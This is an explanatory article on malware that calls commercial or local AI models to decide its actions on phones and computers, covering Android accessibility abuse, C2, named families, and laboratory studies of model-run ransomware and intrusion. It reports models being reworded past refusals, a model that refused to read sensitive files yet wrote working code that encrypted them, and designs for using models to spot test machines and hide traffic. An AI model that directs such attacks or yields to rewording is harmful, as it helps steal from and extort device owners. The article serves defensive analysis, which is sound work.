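# Malware directed by AI model APIs on phones and other devices

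## From scripted malware to malware that asks a model

Malware is software that acts against the interests of the owner of the device it runs on. Most malware is scripted, meaning that its author decided in advance what it would do and under which conditions, and it follows the same rules on every device. A newer kind, model-directed malware, leaves some of those decisions to a commercial AI model. While running, it sends the model a description of the infected device, receives an action in reply and carries it out. The model runs in a company's data centre, and its only information about the device is what the malware sends.

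The difference is clearest on phones, where criminals often make money with malware that presses buttons in other apps, especially banking apps.

### Implants and command and control

An implant is a malicious program that an attacker leaves running on a victim's device. It connects to the attacker's servers to send back stolen data and receive new instructions. Security researchers call this channel and the servers command and control, or C2.

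CERT Polska's *Analysis of FvncBot campaign* (2026), from Poland's national computer emergency team, describes a typical phone implant. The victim installs an app that looks like a security token from a Polish bank. That app installs a second one, disguised as part of Android, which asks the victim to switch on a setting labelled "System Update". The implant then registers the phone with the attacker's server, receives credentials for that one device and checks for orders, by default every five minutes. It reports what the victim types and regularly signals that it is still running. If the attacker wants closer control, the implant opens a live session that lets the attacker tap and swipe on the victim's screen remotely.

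In a live session, a person views the phone's screen remotely and chooses what to press, so the implant's own code determines very little.

### How malware presses buttons in other apps

Android normally keeps apps apart, so a game cannot read a banking app's screen or press its buttons. The accessibility service is the main exception. It exists for people who cannot easily see or touch a screen, and Google restricts it to assisting users with disabilities, according to the Android Developers page *AccessibilityService*. An app with this access can read what other apps display, take screenshots and perform gestures. Only the user can turn it on, in the phone's settings, which is why FvncBot uses a fake "System Update" to get the user to do so.

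The service receives the screen as an interface tree, a structured list of everything on display. According to Android Developers' *AccessibilityNodeInfo*, each entry in the tree represents part of the window's content and lists the actions it accepts. A settings page might appear as a list of rows, each containing a label and a switch. FvncBot's copy of the tree records each element's text, description, identifier, role and position.

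*DVa* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes how malware uses this to take control. The malware registers as an accessibility service. Whenever something changes in another app, such as a window opening or a button being pressed, Android notifies the service and gives it access to the tree. The malware reads the tree, sends anything valuable to its C2 server and has Android click an element, and the other app responds as if the user had tapped it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Input Injection* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists 14 malware families that work this way. According to the entry, password managers legitimately use one of these methods, inserting text into fields.

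### Where fixed scripts break

Scripted phone malware needs a written routine for each thing it does on the screen. Trend Micro's *TgToxic Malware’s Automated Framework Targets Southeast Asia Android Users* describes TgToxic, which targeted people in Taiwan, Indonesia and Thailand from July 2022. Its developers wrote it with Easyclick, a legitimate tool for automating app tests. On a command from the server, TgToxic blacks out the screen and opens the victim's cryptocurrency wallet. It then checks the type of coin, presses the transfer button, fills in the recipient and the amount, enters the stolen password and confirms, always in that order. If the wallet's developer adds a screen partway through, the script has no step for it.

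A script also needs a way to find the button. The crudest is to tap a fixed point on the screen, but a phone with a different display has something else there. Matching the button's text is more reliable, but it works only in the languages the script covers. Cleafy's *A new TrickMo saga* (2024) describes a banking trojan with a file of automatic clicks for accepting permissions, blocking system updates and preventing its own removal. The file looks for German and English words such as "Aktivieren" and "Uninstall". On a phone set to Polish, those rules would presumably match nothing until the attackers sent a new file, which TrickMo can download from its server. Trend Micro found that CherryBlos, another Android malware family, watches the Binance app for just the three words "Withdrawal", "Confirm" and "Submit".

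Phone makers also arrange Android's settings menus differently. A help page on codekk for a small developer-tools app gives separate directions to the same accessibility setting, which is under "Installed apps" on a Samsung phone, "Installed services" on a Samsung tablet, and "Additional settings" and then "Downloaded apps" on a Xiaomi phone. The security company ESET identifies these differences as the weakness of hardcoded taps, coordinates and element names, which can fail when the device, Android version or manufacturer's design changes.

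Malware authors have mostly responded by writing more routines. Xu and colleagues examined 9,850 samples that request accessibility access and found 4,291 that attacked particular apps, 215 apps in all. Each targeted app had an average of 13.9 different routines written for its screens. One family, Cerberus, checks which apps the victim has, then downloads the code for those. Writing these routines is a lot of work, and it has to be repeated whenever an app changes its layout, but criminals evidently find it worthwhile. TrickMo dates from 2019, and ThreatFabric's *New TrickMo Variant* reports that a new version is replacing the old one in active campaigns and has moved its C2 to a different network. So scripted malware is far from obsolete, and to be worth using, a model has to offer attackers something that more routines do not.

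### Asking a model instead

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text in reply. Many current models also take in images. The most capable ones run on their developers' servers, and other programs reach them through a model API, a network interface that accepts a request and returns the model's answer. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who has the key can make requests on that account from any program. Open-weight models, however, can be downloaded by anyone and run without the developer's servers.

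A model on a server has no direct access to a phone's screen or controls. To build a phone assistant on one, a developer has to add a part that describes the screen and a part that acts on it, and the accessibility service can supply both. The available actions include finding a button by its label, identifier or description, tapping a point, swiping, scrolling, typing, and reading all the text on the screen, according to the documentation of one small Android automation project hosted on Mintlify. None of these actions requires a language model, but the assistant uses one to choose which action comes next.

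Suppose the owner of a phone asks such an assistant to switch on dark mode.

The assistant reads the interface tree of the home screen and sends it to the model along with the owner's request. The model answers that the assistant should open the Settings app, and the assistant does so. Now the screen is different, so the assistant reads the tree again and sends the new one. It contains a row with the label "Display", whose corners lie at (0, 840) and (1080, 1020), counted in pixels across and down from the top left. The model replies with a tap at the middle of that row:

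((0 + 1080) / 2, (840 + 1020) / 2) = (540, 930)

The assistant performs the tap. The third tree shows a switch called "Dark theme", marked as off, and the model returns an instruction to tap it. The fourth tree shows the same switch marked as on. The model returns a message that the task is complete, and the assistant stops.

This cycle of observing the device, asking the model, acting on the answer and observing again is a decision loop. Without the final observation, the assistant could not tell whether the switch had moved. On a German phone the row would read "Anzeige" and might sit lower down, but the model would still pick it because it chooses by the label's meaning. If the manufacturer has put dark mode one menu deeper, the loop runs once more. A script that always taps (540, 930) would open whatever was at that position.

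The loop can fail if the tree describes the screen inaccurately. Google's documentation warns that an entry in the tree can be out of date, because the screen may change at any moment, and an app that draws its own controls also supplies their descriptions. An assistant can instead send a screenshot, which shows the model what a person would see. The model then has to work out where the button is from the picture, whereas the tree gives its exact position. In either case, the model may misread the screen and choose the wrong action.

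These steps work whether or not the owner asked for them, so an implant with accessibility access can run the same loop towards a goal its author chose.

### Four roles for a model in an attack

The phrase "AI malware" covers several quite different arrangements. They differ in who decides what happens on the victim's device.

An attacker can use a model to help write malware before deploying it. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reviews several research systems that do this. One of them, MalGEN, divides planning, coding and assembly among cooperating modules. Another, LLMalMorph, rewrites existing malware function by function so that antivirus programs no longer recognise it. The finished program neither contains nor contacts a model, so once it is on a device it is scripted malware like any other.

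A model can also generate code while the malware runs. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) describes an early proof of concept (a program built to show that an attack is possible, without real victims) by the security company HYAS. It was a keylogger (a program that records typing) that fetched some of its functions from OpenAI's API at run time and kept them only in memory. Oesch and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, built a version that needs no outside service because it uses an open-weight model already present on the victim's machine. Its script describes the functions it needs, and the model writes their code. The malware's author still decided the program's purpose and the order of its steps.

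In a third arrangement, the model relays a human's orders. The best-known early example is *RatGPT* (Beckerich, Plein and Coronado, August 2023), a proof of concept that used ChatGPT as a go-between for command and control (C2). A program on the victim's computer asked ChatGPT to look up a web page where the attacker had posted a command. A plugin, one of the add-ons that then connected ChatGPT to outside services, fetched the page. ChatGPT included the command in its answer, and the program executed it and sent the results back by the same route. The victim's computer never contacted the attacker's server directly, and its traffic looked like ordinary ChatGPT use to a network monitor. In the demonstration, the researchers used this method to read a password file they had planted.

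RatGPT worked, but only just. ChatGPT also had to write part of the program at the start, and its code sometimes lacked functions the program needed. In one early test, the researchers wanted the tenth Fibonacci number and expected 34, but repeated attempts gave 47, 38, 39 and 21. OpenAI capped the number of messages to GPT-4, and the program used six before the attacker could send a first command, then another each time it checked for new commands. Plugins disappeared from ChatGPT's list during the project. These were limits of ChatGPT in mid-2023, and RatGPT is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that a public AI service could act as an intermediary between an implant and its operator, though the operator still made all the decisions.

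The remaining role, choosing the next action, is the only one that makes malware model-directed in the sense used here. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You et al., 2026) draws the same line for remote access trojans, which let an attacker operate a computer remotely. Traditional ones give the attacker visibility and control, and "agentic" ones add decision-making. The idea dates from about the same time as RatGPT. In June 2023, *LLM meets Malware* (Paganini, 2023) presented a proof of concept in which a model took part in reconnaissance, reasoning, planning and execution. Malware of this kind found since then includes PromptSpy and RatHat on phones and CLOSEDQUORUM on computers.

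Run-time code generation and relaying are still relevant because both established the use of model calls from inside an implant. The categories also overlap in practice. For example, when a program prompts a model for "code to find the valuable files", the model's output determines which files count as valuable.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Claims about model-directed malware rest on four kinds of evidence, and they do not carry equal weight.

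Some claims about this malware come from reasoning about its design. You et al. describe an architecture for a trojan with a small model inside it. They present it as a forward-looking design that they did not build, and they call such trojans an emerging risk rather than a mature class of malware. This kind of reasoning can be fairly reliable about what malware depends on. For example, we can tell without an experiment that an implant that needs a remote model for every step will stall when the network blocks the connection. But the design gives little evidence of how well the model would choose those steps.

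Researchers can measure that in the laboratory by building the system, running it on machines they own and counting how often it succeeds. The result holds for the models, tasks and defences they tested, but RatGPT shows how quickly a service used in a test can change.

A captured sample is malware that someone outside the laboratory made. Analysts can take it apart and establish what it can do, often in great detail, but that doesn't establish whether anyone has used it in the wild, meaning against real victims. Many samples come from VirusTotal, a website where anyone, including a file's author, can upload a file for scanning. CERT Polska had not identified how the FvncBot app was reaching people, even though its servers were running and its bank logos were in place.

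Records of live operations come closest to showing whether malware is in real use or only an experiment. Cleafy got into poorly protected folders on TrickMo's C2 server and found 12 gigabytes of files from infected phones, including passwords, identity documents and private photographs. These files showed that TrickMo was in real use. For model-directed malware, some of the most useful records would be the requests and answers in the model providers' logs, but outsiders see only what the providers publish.

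## What the attacker gains and loses by handing decisions to a model API

Calling a model API lets malware handle screens its author never saw, but it also makes the malware slower, less predictable, and dependent on a company that can cut off its access. We can work out much of this from the designs of model-directed and fixed-code malware, before looking at any attacks. The table compares a typical case of each, though real malware often uses a model for some decisions and fixed code for the rest.

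| | Scripted malware | Model-directed malware |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar device or app | Fails unless the author wrote a routine for it | Can often find the right button by its meaning |
| Human labour | Mostly writing and updating routines | Less writing, and little work per victim if the model chooses well |
| Speed | Acts as soon as the screen is ready | Waits for an answer before each action |
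| Cost | Almost nothing per extra victim | A fee for every request |
| Reliability | Consistent on screens the author planned for | Varies, with errors building up over long tasks |
| Network traffic | Connects to the attacker's server | Connects to a model provider, and usually to the attacker's server too |
| Takedown | Defenders block or seize the attacker's servers | The model provider can also cut off access |
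| What a sample contains | The steps and the conditions for them | Instructions to the model, possible actions and sometimes an API key, but not the decisions |

### Unfamiliar screens and operators' time

PromptSpy, an Android implant that ESET found in February 2026, shows where a model is useful to an attacker. It tries to lock itself in the phone's list of recent apps so that neither the user nor Android closes it. The gesture for this differs between manufacturers, so PromptSpy sends the interface tree to Google's Gemini model and performs the gesture Gemini returns. ESET concludes that attackers can use this method to adapt to "more or less any device, layout, or OS version". ESET inferred this from the code, as it had not detected PromptSpy on any phone its products monitor.

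A model can also make new tasks easier to add. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), PromptSpy keeps its general instructions to the model separate from the goal, so the group believes the malware's developers planned to use it for several kinds of task. Without a model, a developer would have to write and test a routine for each task, but with one, a new goal might take only a sentence. In the samples ESET examined, however, the goal was fixed in the code.

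How much labour a model saves depends on what the attacker was doing before. In a live remote-control session, an operator works on one victim at a time. If each session takes five minutes, an operator can handle 96 victims in an eight-hour shift. A script has no such limit, but it works only on the apps and phones it was written for. A model is most useful for victims whose phones the script does not cover and who are not worth five minutes of an operator's time. PromptSpy has not replaced its operators, who still view the phone's screen and control it remotely after the model has locked the app in place.

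Using a model also slows each step, because the malware has to send a request to the provider and wait for an answer. If that takes three seconds, 20 steps take an extra minute. PromptSpy shows the victim a "Loading, please wait" screen in the meantime, but even a minute of this might make someone holding the phone suspicious.

### Effort displacement

Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, calls a larger version of this saving "effort displacement". Fetterman, who works at Cisco's threat research group Talos, argues that AI has so far mainly given attackers speed and scale. They write phishing messages faster and produce more variants of a program, but a person still picks the targets and directs the attack. Effort displacement moves a whole phase of the attack from the operator to the system, so the operator's attention and working hours no longer limit that phase.

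Fetterman's example is CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows implant designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It asks up to four commercial models what to do next and carries out the most common answer, with no operator and no C2 server run by the attacker. Talos established this by reading the code. The public version contained placeholder API keys, so the researchers never saw the whole system run, and they have not confirmed that anyone has used it in a real attack.

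Older malware also displaced effort. A worm copies itself from computer to computer without anyone directing it. In a botnet, a network of infected devices under one operator's control, a single order can set thousands of machines to work. TgToxic, the Android malware described earlier, completes a cryptocurrency transfer by itself once its server sends the command. None of them needs an operator's constant attention. Fetterman's definition fits all three, so it does not by itself distinguish model-directed malware from older malware.

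The more important difference is in which phases of an attack the attacker can automate. A worm can spread unattended because its author knew in advance what it should look for, such as a flaw in a particular program. Nobody can write rules in advance for every settings menu, or for deciding which of a stranger's documents are valuable. Attackers have mostly needed people for this work because it involves interpreting unfamiliar text and screens. If a model can do it reliably, malware that uses the model would differ in kind from worms and botnets, which left that work to people.

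By this standard, CLOSEDQUORUM is closer to older automation than its panel of models suggests. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists its options, which include stealing data, hiding code inside another program and keeping the implant on the computer. The malware's developer wrote the code for each of these, and the models only pick one. Another option, "move", has no code in the sample Talos analysed, so choosing it would presumably do nothing. A few fixed rules could probably produce the same choices, for example securing the implant first and then stealing the passwords.

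Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) makes a similar objection to current AI-driven malware in general. It says the practical effect has been limited so far and that a decision tree, which is a set of if-then rules, could easily reproduce much of it. It predicts a bigger gain when models start choosing victims and files. Ransomware, for example, encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. In a 2022 test that the paper cites, well-known families took between a couple of minutes and several hours to encrypt a large set of files. A model that identified the few files a victim most needed might let attackers finish in seconds and avoid alarms that count changed files. Even a slow decision would then save time overall. This is a forecast, but decision trees are bad at this kind of judgement.

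### Twenty steps in a row

An attacker can hand over a whole phase only if the system usually finishes it, and over a long task, small error rates add up. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds with the same probability, and one failure ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the single-step probability multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

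A model that gets 95% of its steps right would therefore fail at almost two-thirds of these tasks. If its error rate per step fell from 5% to 1%, it would complete more than twice as many.

In practice, one mistake does not always ruin the task. The decision loop reads the screen again after every action, so if the wrong menu opens, the model can go back. PromptSpy's instructions tell the model to report success only when the screen shows evidence of it. Suppose this kind of check catches every failure and the malware retries each failed step once. A step then fails only if both attempts do:

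1 − 0.05² = 0.9975

0.9975^20 ≈ 0.95

The same model now completes about 95% of tasks. If the check catches only four failures in five, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the whole task with probability 0.988^20, or about 79%. So one retry with an imperfect check helps almost as much as switching to a model that completes 99% of steps without retries.

These figures are calculated as if a second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first. That is optimistic, because a model that misreads a badly labelled button will probably misread it again. Retrying is also no use after a mistake that cannot be undone, such as blocking the victim's bank card or triggering a fraud warning.

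CLOSEDQUORUM's use of several models could also reduce errors. If three models are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right 99.3% of the time, which gives an 86% chance of completing 20 steps. However, the models may make the same mistakes, and using three triples the number of requests. Fetterman describes the use of several models mainly as a way to keep going when one refuses or does not respond.

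A good script is hard to beat on the phones it was made for, because it presses the same correct buttons every time. A model has the advantage where the script would fail completely, since even a 36% success rate is an improvement there. The 95% figure is only an example, but researchers have measured actual success rates in laboratory tests.

### The price of a decision

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of a longer one. Suppose each request contains 6,000 tokens, mostly the interface tree. Twenty requests then contain 120,000 tokens. Prices differ widely between models and change often, but at a round figure of $1 per million tokens the cost is:

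120,000 × $1 / 1,000,000 = $0.12

The task would cost about one cent at a tenth of that price and $1.20 at ten times that price. The model's answers add only a little to the cost because an instruction to tap a button is short.

Five minutes of work on the same task by an operator who earns $10 an hour costs about 83 cents, roughly seven times as much as the model at $1 per million tokens. At these rates, the model is cheaper whenever it saves more than 43 seconds of the operator's time.

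The comparison changes if the model needs a record of its earlier steps. PromptSpy saves its earlier prompts to Gemini and the answers so that the model can follow a task over several steps. If every request repeated all the earlier screens, the first would contain 6,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the twentieth 120,000. The twenty requests would total 6,000 × 210 = 1.26 million tokens and cost $1.26, more than the operator would cost. Repeating only some of the earlier screens would cost less than this, but more than repeating none.

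The model looks less attractive when compared with a script. Suppose writing a script takes eight hours, or $80 at the same wage. The model's fees reach $80 after about 670 victims, and the script is cheaper from then on, at least until the app changes its layout. On these numbers, attackers have little reason to pay for a model to operate a popular banking app on a common phone. A model makes more sense for rare phones, small banks and apps that change often.

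Attackers may not pay full price for model access. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers abuse free trials and move from one account to the next to subsidise their use of models. If they use a stolen API key, the key's owner gets the bill. So cost alone is unlikely to stop anyone from building this kind of malware.

### Living off the LLM

Instead of bringing their own tools, intruders often use legitimate programs already on the computer, such as Windows' own administration tools, so there may be no malicious file for antivirus software to recognise. Security researchers call this "living off the land". Oesch and colleagues extend the idea to large language models (LLMs) and call it "living off the LLM".

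Oesch and colleagues' argument is mainly about models installed on the victim's own computer, like the one in their proof of concept. The file that first arrives contains little that looks malicious. The computer also does not have to contact a model provider, which they see as the advantage over earlier experiments that used a remote API, because a company's network filters could block it.

Other researchers apply the same reasoning to hosted models. Check Point Research says companies often allow connections to AI services by default and rarely treat them as a sensitive route out of the network. CLOSEDQUORUM contacts addresses that thousands of legitimate applications use every day, as Fetterman points out, so blocking those addresses could interrupt ordinary work. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, reports finding malware that hides its traffic among requests to model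 APIs.

This helps the attacker in an office, where someone may be watching the network. It matters less on a personal phone, which often uses a home or mobile connection that no security team monitors. Malware may still need the attacker's server for other purposes. PromptSpy receives its Gemini key from a C2 server and uses the same server for remote control, so a suspicious connection remains. Even malware that receives no commands has to send stolen passwords somewhere. Network defenders can also check which program is making the requests, since malware can contact a trusted address too.

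An attacker who uses a model already on the victim's computer doesn't need an API provider, but can't choose the model. Many computers have no model installed, and one that is installed may refuse the attacker's requests. In a preliminary test by Oesch and colleagues, a small Gemma model readily wrote code to list files but refused to write a spying tool until they reworded the request. They suggest that organisations treat a model's tendency to refuse as a security feature when deciding which models to install.

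An attacker could instead put a model inside the malware, but for now a hosted model is usually more practical. Hortea and colleagues tested seven models small enough to be candidates, with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They limited the size partly because a larger model might alert software that monitors the computer's memory and processor use. In October 2026, they concluded that even these models were still too demanding for widespread use in malware. Check Point Research also expects attackers to prefer APIs, because a bundled model makes the malware much larger and harder to update.

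### Relying on someone else's model

A hosted model makes part of the attack depend on a company that has good reasons to stop it. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) calls this "a new operational dependency for adversaries". Fetterman lists several ways this dependency can fail, including refusals, limits on the number of requests, and answers in a format the malware cannot read.

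A model's refusals may hinder attackers less than they seem to. A request to press "Allow" on a settings page can look the same whether it comes from malware or from an assistant for a blind user. Cisco Talos studied material that attackers left behind and found that guardrails, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, provided little protection. Most of the attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques. But many of them were using AI for tasks such as writing code, where a person can read a refusal and try again. An implant can respond to a refusal only in ways its author prepared. CLOSEDQUORUM, for example, just waits and repeats the request if none of its models gives a usable answer.

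The provider also receives information that an attacker would normally keep private, including a description of the victim's device and, in some designs, stolen documents. With ordinary C2, investigators have to get into the attacker's server to see such information, as Cleafy did with TrickMo. If the model provider keeps the requests, it has a record of the attack that the attacker cannot delete. That record is useful only if someone recognises what the requests are for, which may be difficult when each one contains a single ordinary screen.

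The provider can then revoke the API key, and every implant that shares it loses access to the model. PromptSpy's developers seem to have anticipated this, because its C2 server can send a new key to the installed app. This limits the effect of a revocation, but it makes the attacker dependent on a server that defenders can block. Revoking keys doesn't stop malware from using services that need no key. Check Point Research found two AI chat websites that malware could use without an account, and reported the problem to the companies that run them.

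A provider can also break malware without knowing that it exists. *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) describes a program that asked GPT-4 to write ransomware through an OpenAI interface that has since become outdated. When a provider shuts down an old interface or model, malware that depends on it stops getting answers. A replacement model might also respond differently to the same instructions. Like a script, model-directed malware has to keep up with changes in the apps it attacks, but it also has to keep up with changes in the model.

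Some attackers may prefer to put the model behind their own C2 server. The implant would then contact only that server, which would pass questions to the model and return its decisions. Check Point Research expects such designs, and Cisco Talos has since seen attackers combine AI with C2 software. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) reports one such framework in the wild. This arrangement hides the model from anyone watching the victim's network, but the implant's traffic no longer blends in with ordinary AI traffic, and defenders have a server to track down.

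### What an analyst can recover

Analysts who take scripted malware apart can usually find the apps it targets, the words it looks for on the screen and the order in which it presses buttons. In model-directed malware, the model supplies some of these details only while the malware is running, and they may be different next time. Running the sample on an isolated test computer might reveal them, but only if the sample's API key still works. Check Point Research warns that malware could also use the model to judge whether it is on a test machine and do nothing if it is. Code that a model writes at run time is also a problem for antivirus signatures, the known patterns that scanners look for in files.

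The file can still reveal a lot, because a prompt may state the malware's purpose in ordinary language, which is easier to read than machine code. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe how their team at the security company SentinelOne looked for new samples by searching a year of files on VirusTotal for prompts and API keys. The team found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left their keys inside by mistake, according to Paganini, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI malware exists. But the search uncovered MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware with a language model built into its operation. An attacker who sends the key later from a server, as PromptSpy's developers do, can avoid a search for keys, although the prompt may still reveal the malware.

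Defenders can also watch what a program does. An implant that steals passwords has to open the place where they are stored, whether a script or a model chose that step. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, offers some support for this approach. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on the company's customers' computers, and its existing products raised alerts for all 12. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but does not help it escape detection.

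That conclusion is too broad for model-directed malware. The data from customers' computers ends in June 2025, before researchers discovered PromptSpy or CLOSEDQUORUM. Seven of the 12 samples were versions of FunkSec, ransomware probably written with a model's help. The rest included a fake recipe app and a fake Dropbox installer. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as getting instructions from a model while running.

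## Laboratory tests of model-directed attacks

In 2025 ESET found ransomware that used a language model to write its attack code while running. The company named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but it was an academic proof of concept, as You et al. note. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues built it at New York University to test whether a model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish without a person directing it, as they describe in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025).

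### Ransomware 3.0

In their experiment, Raz and colleagues assumed that the program was already running on the victim's machine with an ordinary user's rights and could reach a model. They left out gaining administrator rights, spreading to other computers, hiding from security software and negotiating the ransom.

The attack has four phases. In reconnaissance, the program collects basic facts about the machine and lists the user's files. In the leverage phase, the model picks out files likely to be sensitive and tries to read them. In the launch phase, it decides whether to encrypt the files, copy them to the attacker's server or destroy them, and writes code to do so. Finally, it writes a ransom note. After most pieces of code run, the model checks the output and tries again if the code didn't work.

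Raz and colleagues fixed the order of the phases in advance and let the model decide only which files to attack and what to do to them, so the prototype is partly model-directed.

Researchers tested a model-directed attack on a Windows PC, a company server and a small computer that stood in for an industrial controller. For each machine, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files and hid ten sensitive files in each set. They ran two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B (20 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B (120 billion), on their own server, partly because commercial providers block such requests and may suspend the account. The tests therefore didn't measure how much of the attack a commercial model API would have allowed.

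The table shows how many of the hidden files each model picked out and how often it then read them.

| Machine | Hidden files found, 20B | Hidden files found, 120B | Runs that read the contents, 20B | Runs that read the contents, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% | 90% | 20% |
| Company server | 72% | 78% | 100% | 10% |
| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% | 90% | 40% |

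Across all three machines, the smaller model found 63% of the hidden files and the larger one 69%. Both models worked from a list of file names. On the PC and the server, many file names, such as "Family_SSN_List.csv", revealed their contents, and a search for a few obvious words would also have found some of these files. The controller was harder because its important files included safety settings and firmware, which do not look private. Raz and colleagues suggest that a model may have to read such files to see why they matter.

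These percentages measure only the share of hidden files that a model found. A model that listed every file on the machine would score 100%, so they are a poor measure of how selective the models were. The paper also reports that the larger model had a 100% success rate for choosing targets on the controller, and it defines success as finding all ten files. A model that found 48% of the files could not have had that success rate, so the lower figures are safer to use.

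The larger model was better at finding sensitive files but often refused to read them, which didn't stop the attack. In one server run that the researchers examined closely, the model found nine of the ten files and refused to open them. It then wrote working code that encrypted all nine, starting about 75 seconds into the run. The refusal affected only the ransom note, which could not mention what the files contained.

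In every run but one, both models chose to copy files from the PC, encrypt files on the server and destroy files on the controller. The exception was a server run in which the smaller model chose both copying and encryption. Three fixed rules, one per device, would have produced the same choices, so Check Point Research's objection about decision trees applies here too.

The models' response to failed code is better evidence of adaptation. When the models could correct their mistakes, the smaller model's code worked on 90% of the files it had chosen, and the larger model's on 96%. The smaller model had the most trouble with encryption. Its encryption code appeared to work in eight runs but followed the cipher's specification in only one. An attacker could compensate for most of the errors when decrypting, but a few could leave the files easy to unlock or impossible to recover. Ransomware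 gangs need victims to believe that paying will bring their files back, so making files unrecoverable would be a serious fault in a criminal's version.

A complete run used about 23,000 tokens. Raz and colleagues put the cost at $0.70 with GPT-5, or about $30 per million tokens. At the earlier example's price of $1 per million, the same run would cost just over two cents.

### A small model in the decision loop

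Ransomware 3.0 always specified the next phase for the model. *Tiny Enough to Break In* tested whether a model could find its own way into a computer and change its approach when something failed.

For this test, You et al. ran a model and a controller program on the attacker's side of an isolated network and built no implant. The target was Metasploitable2, a deliberately vulnerable virtual machine used to practise attacks. The model, from the Dolphin family, had eight billion parameters and ran on ordinary hardware, with no connection to a model provider.

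The controller first scanned the target for services (programs that accept network connections) and ranked them by how promising they looked. The model received the results and proposed a command. The controller checked that the command fitted the service and had the right target, then ran it and returned the output to the model. If the attempt failed, the model could try again, up to a limit. A service counted as completed only when the agent had verified that it controlled the machine through that service.

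In three runs, the agent attempted 55 of these tasks and completed six, or 10.9%. It completed the same two tasks in every run, out of 21 in one run and 17 in each of the others. One involved a port that gives full control to anyone who connects, and the other involved a file-transfer server. In both cases, the scan results directly indicated the action the model needed to take.

The other services required the model to work something out, and it completed none of them. It often identified important services but chose an unsuitable tool or invented options that the tool didn't have. Some of its commands waited for typed input it couldn't supply. It also treated failures as progress. When the controller reported that an approach had failed, the model often sent the same command again with slightly different wording, so retrying rarely helped.

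You et al. conclude that the architecture worked, since a small local model could run the full decision loop without a person or a cloud service, but that the model reasoned too poorly to be an effective attacker. The scanning, checking and execution are ordinary software, so an attacker could keep them and replace the model with a better one. You et al. expect small models to improve enough to make such attacks effective, but their experiment did not test that prediction.

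The experiment also does not show whether the model contributed anything. The researchers had written the controller's ranking by hand, and it put the open port at the top. A script that worked down the list might have completed the same two tasks. You et al. acknowledge this and say they plan to run such a script as their next experiment. The model may also have memorized the answers, because Metasploitable has been a standard teaching target since 2010 and many guides to it are online.

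In this test, the agent failed on the same services every time, so running it again on the same machine would probably have gained nothing. This weakens You et al.'s argument that a 10% success rate might still be useful to an attacker because another attempt costs almost nothing. Running the agent on thousands of machines would help only if some of them had openings as easy as the ones it exploited, and older automated tools can find those as well.

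### Models small enough to embed

A model with eight billion parameters is still large for a program that is supposed to go unnoticed. Hortea and colleagues tested seven much smaller models, the smallest with 20 million parameters. They asked each model to write two programs that an intruder might want after breaking in, one to list the files on the computer and one to open a backdoor for later access. They asked for each program in Python, which is very common in models' training data, and in Lua, which is much rarer. They then ran the programs in an isolated environment to see whether they worked.

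Under the best conditions, the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, had pass@5 scores of 100% on the two Python programs and the Lua program for listing files, and 99.2% on the Lua backdoor. A pass@5 score estimates the chance that at least one of five attempts works.

A model that fails 40% of the time can still get a perfect pass@5 score. Hortea and colleagues generated ten programs for each prompt. If four of the ten fail, any group of five includes at least one that works, so the score is 100%. Pass@5 is a reasonable measure for malware that can test its code before using it, as in the design Hortea and colleagues describe, but each extra attempt takes time and processor power on the victim's computer.

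Models scored best when the prompt set out the algorithm step by step. This had more effect than other changes to the prompt, such as adding examples, and performance did not rise in proportion to the model's size. But such a prompt leaves the model very little to decide, because the malware's author has already worked out what the program should do and the model turns that description into code.

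The study is much stronger evidence about run-time code generation, as in the HYAS keylogger, than about model-directed malware, because it didn't test whether a model as small as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B could choose a target or decide what to do on an unfamiliar machine. The Dolphin model, which was more than five times as large, struggled with those decisions.

### How well models operate phones

None of these experiments involved a phone. The best evidence about phones comes from developers of legitimate assistants, who measure how often their software completes ordinary tasks. AndroidWorld, one of the main benchmarks, has 116 tasks, such as finding a calendar event or creating a playlist, spread across 20 apps. After each task, a program inspects the app's state, so an assistant gets no credit for wrongly reporting success.

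Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 46.6% for UI-TARS, a model from early 2025. By October 2026, the top seven entries on the public leaderboard had scores between 97.4% and 100%, compared with 80% for people.

Ying and colleagues also ran several agents under identical conditions, all using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash model. Their own agent, Coati, completed an average of 86.5% of the tasks over three trials. Google's Artemis completed 77.6% with the same access to the phone, and two other agents, FinalRun and Midscene, each completed about 59% to 60%. Coati is particularly relevant to malware because it runs as an app on the phone and presses buttons through the accessibility service, as many banking trojans do.

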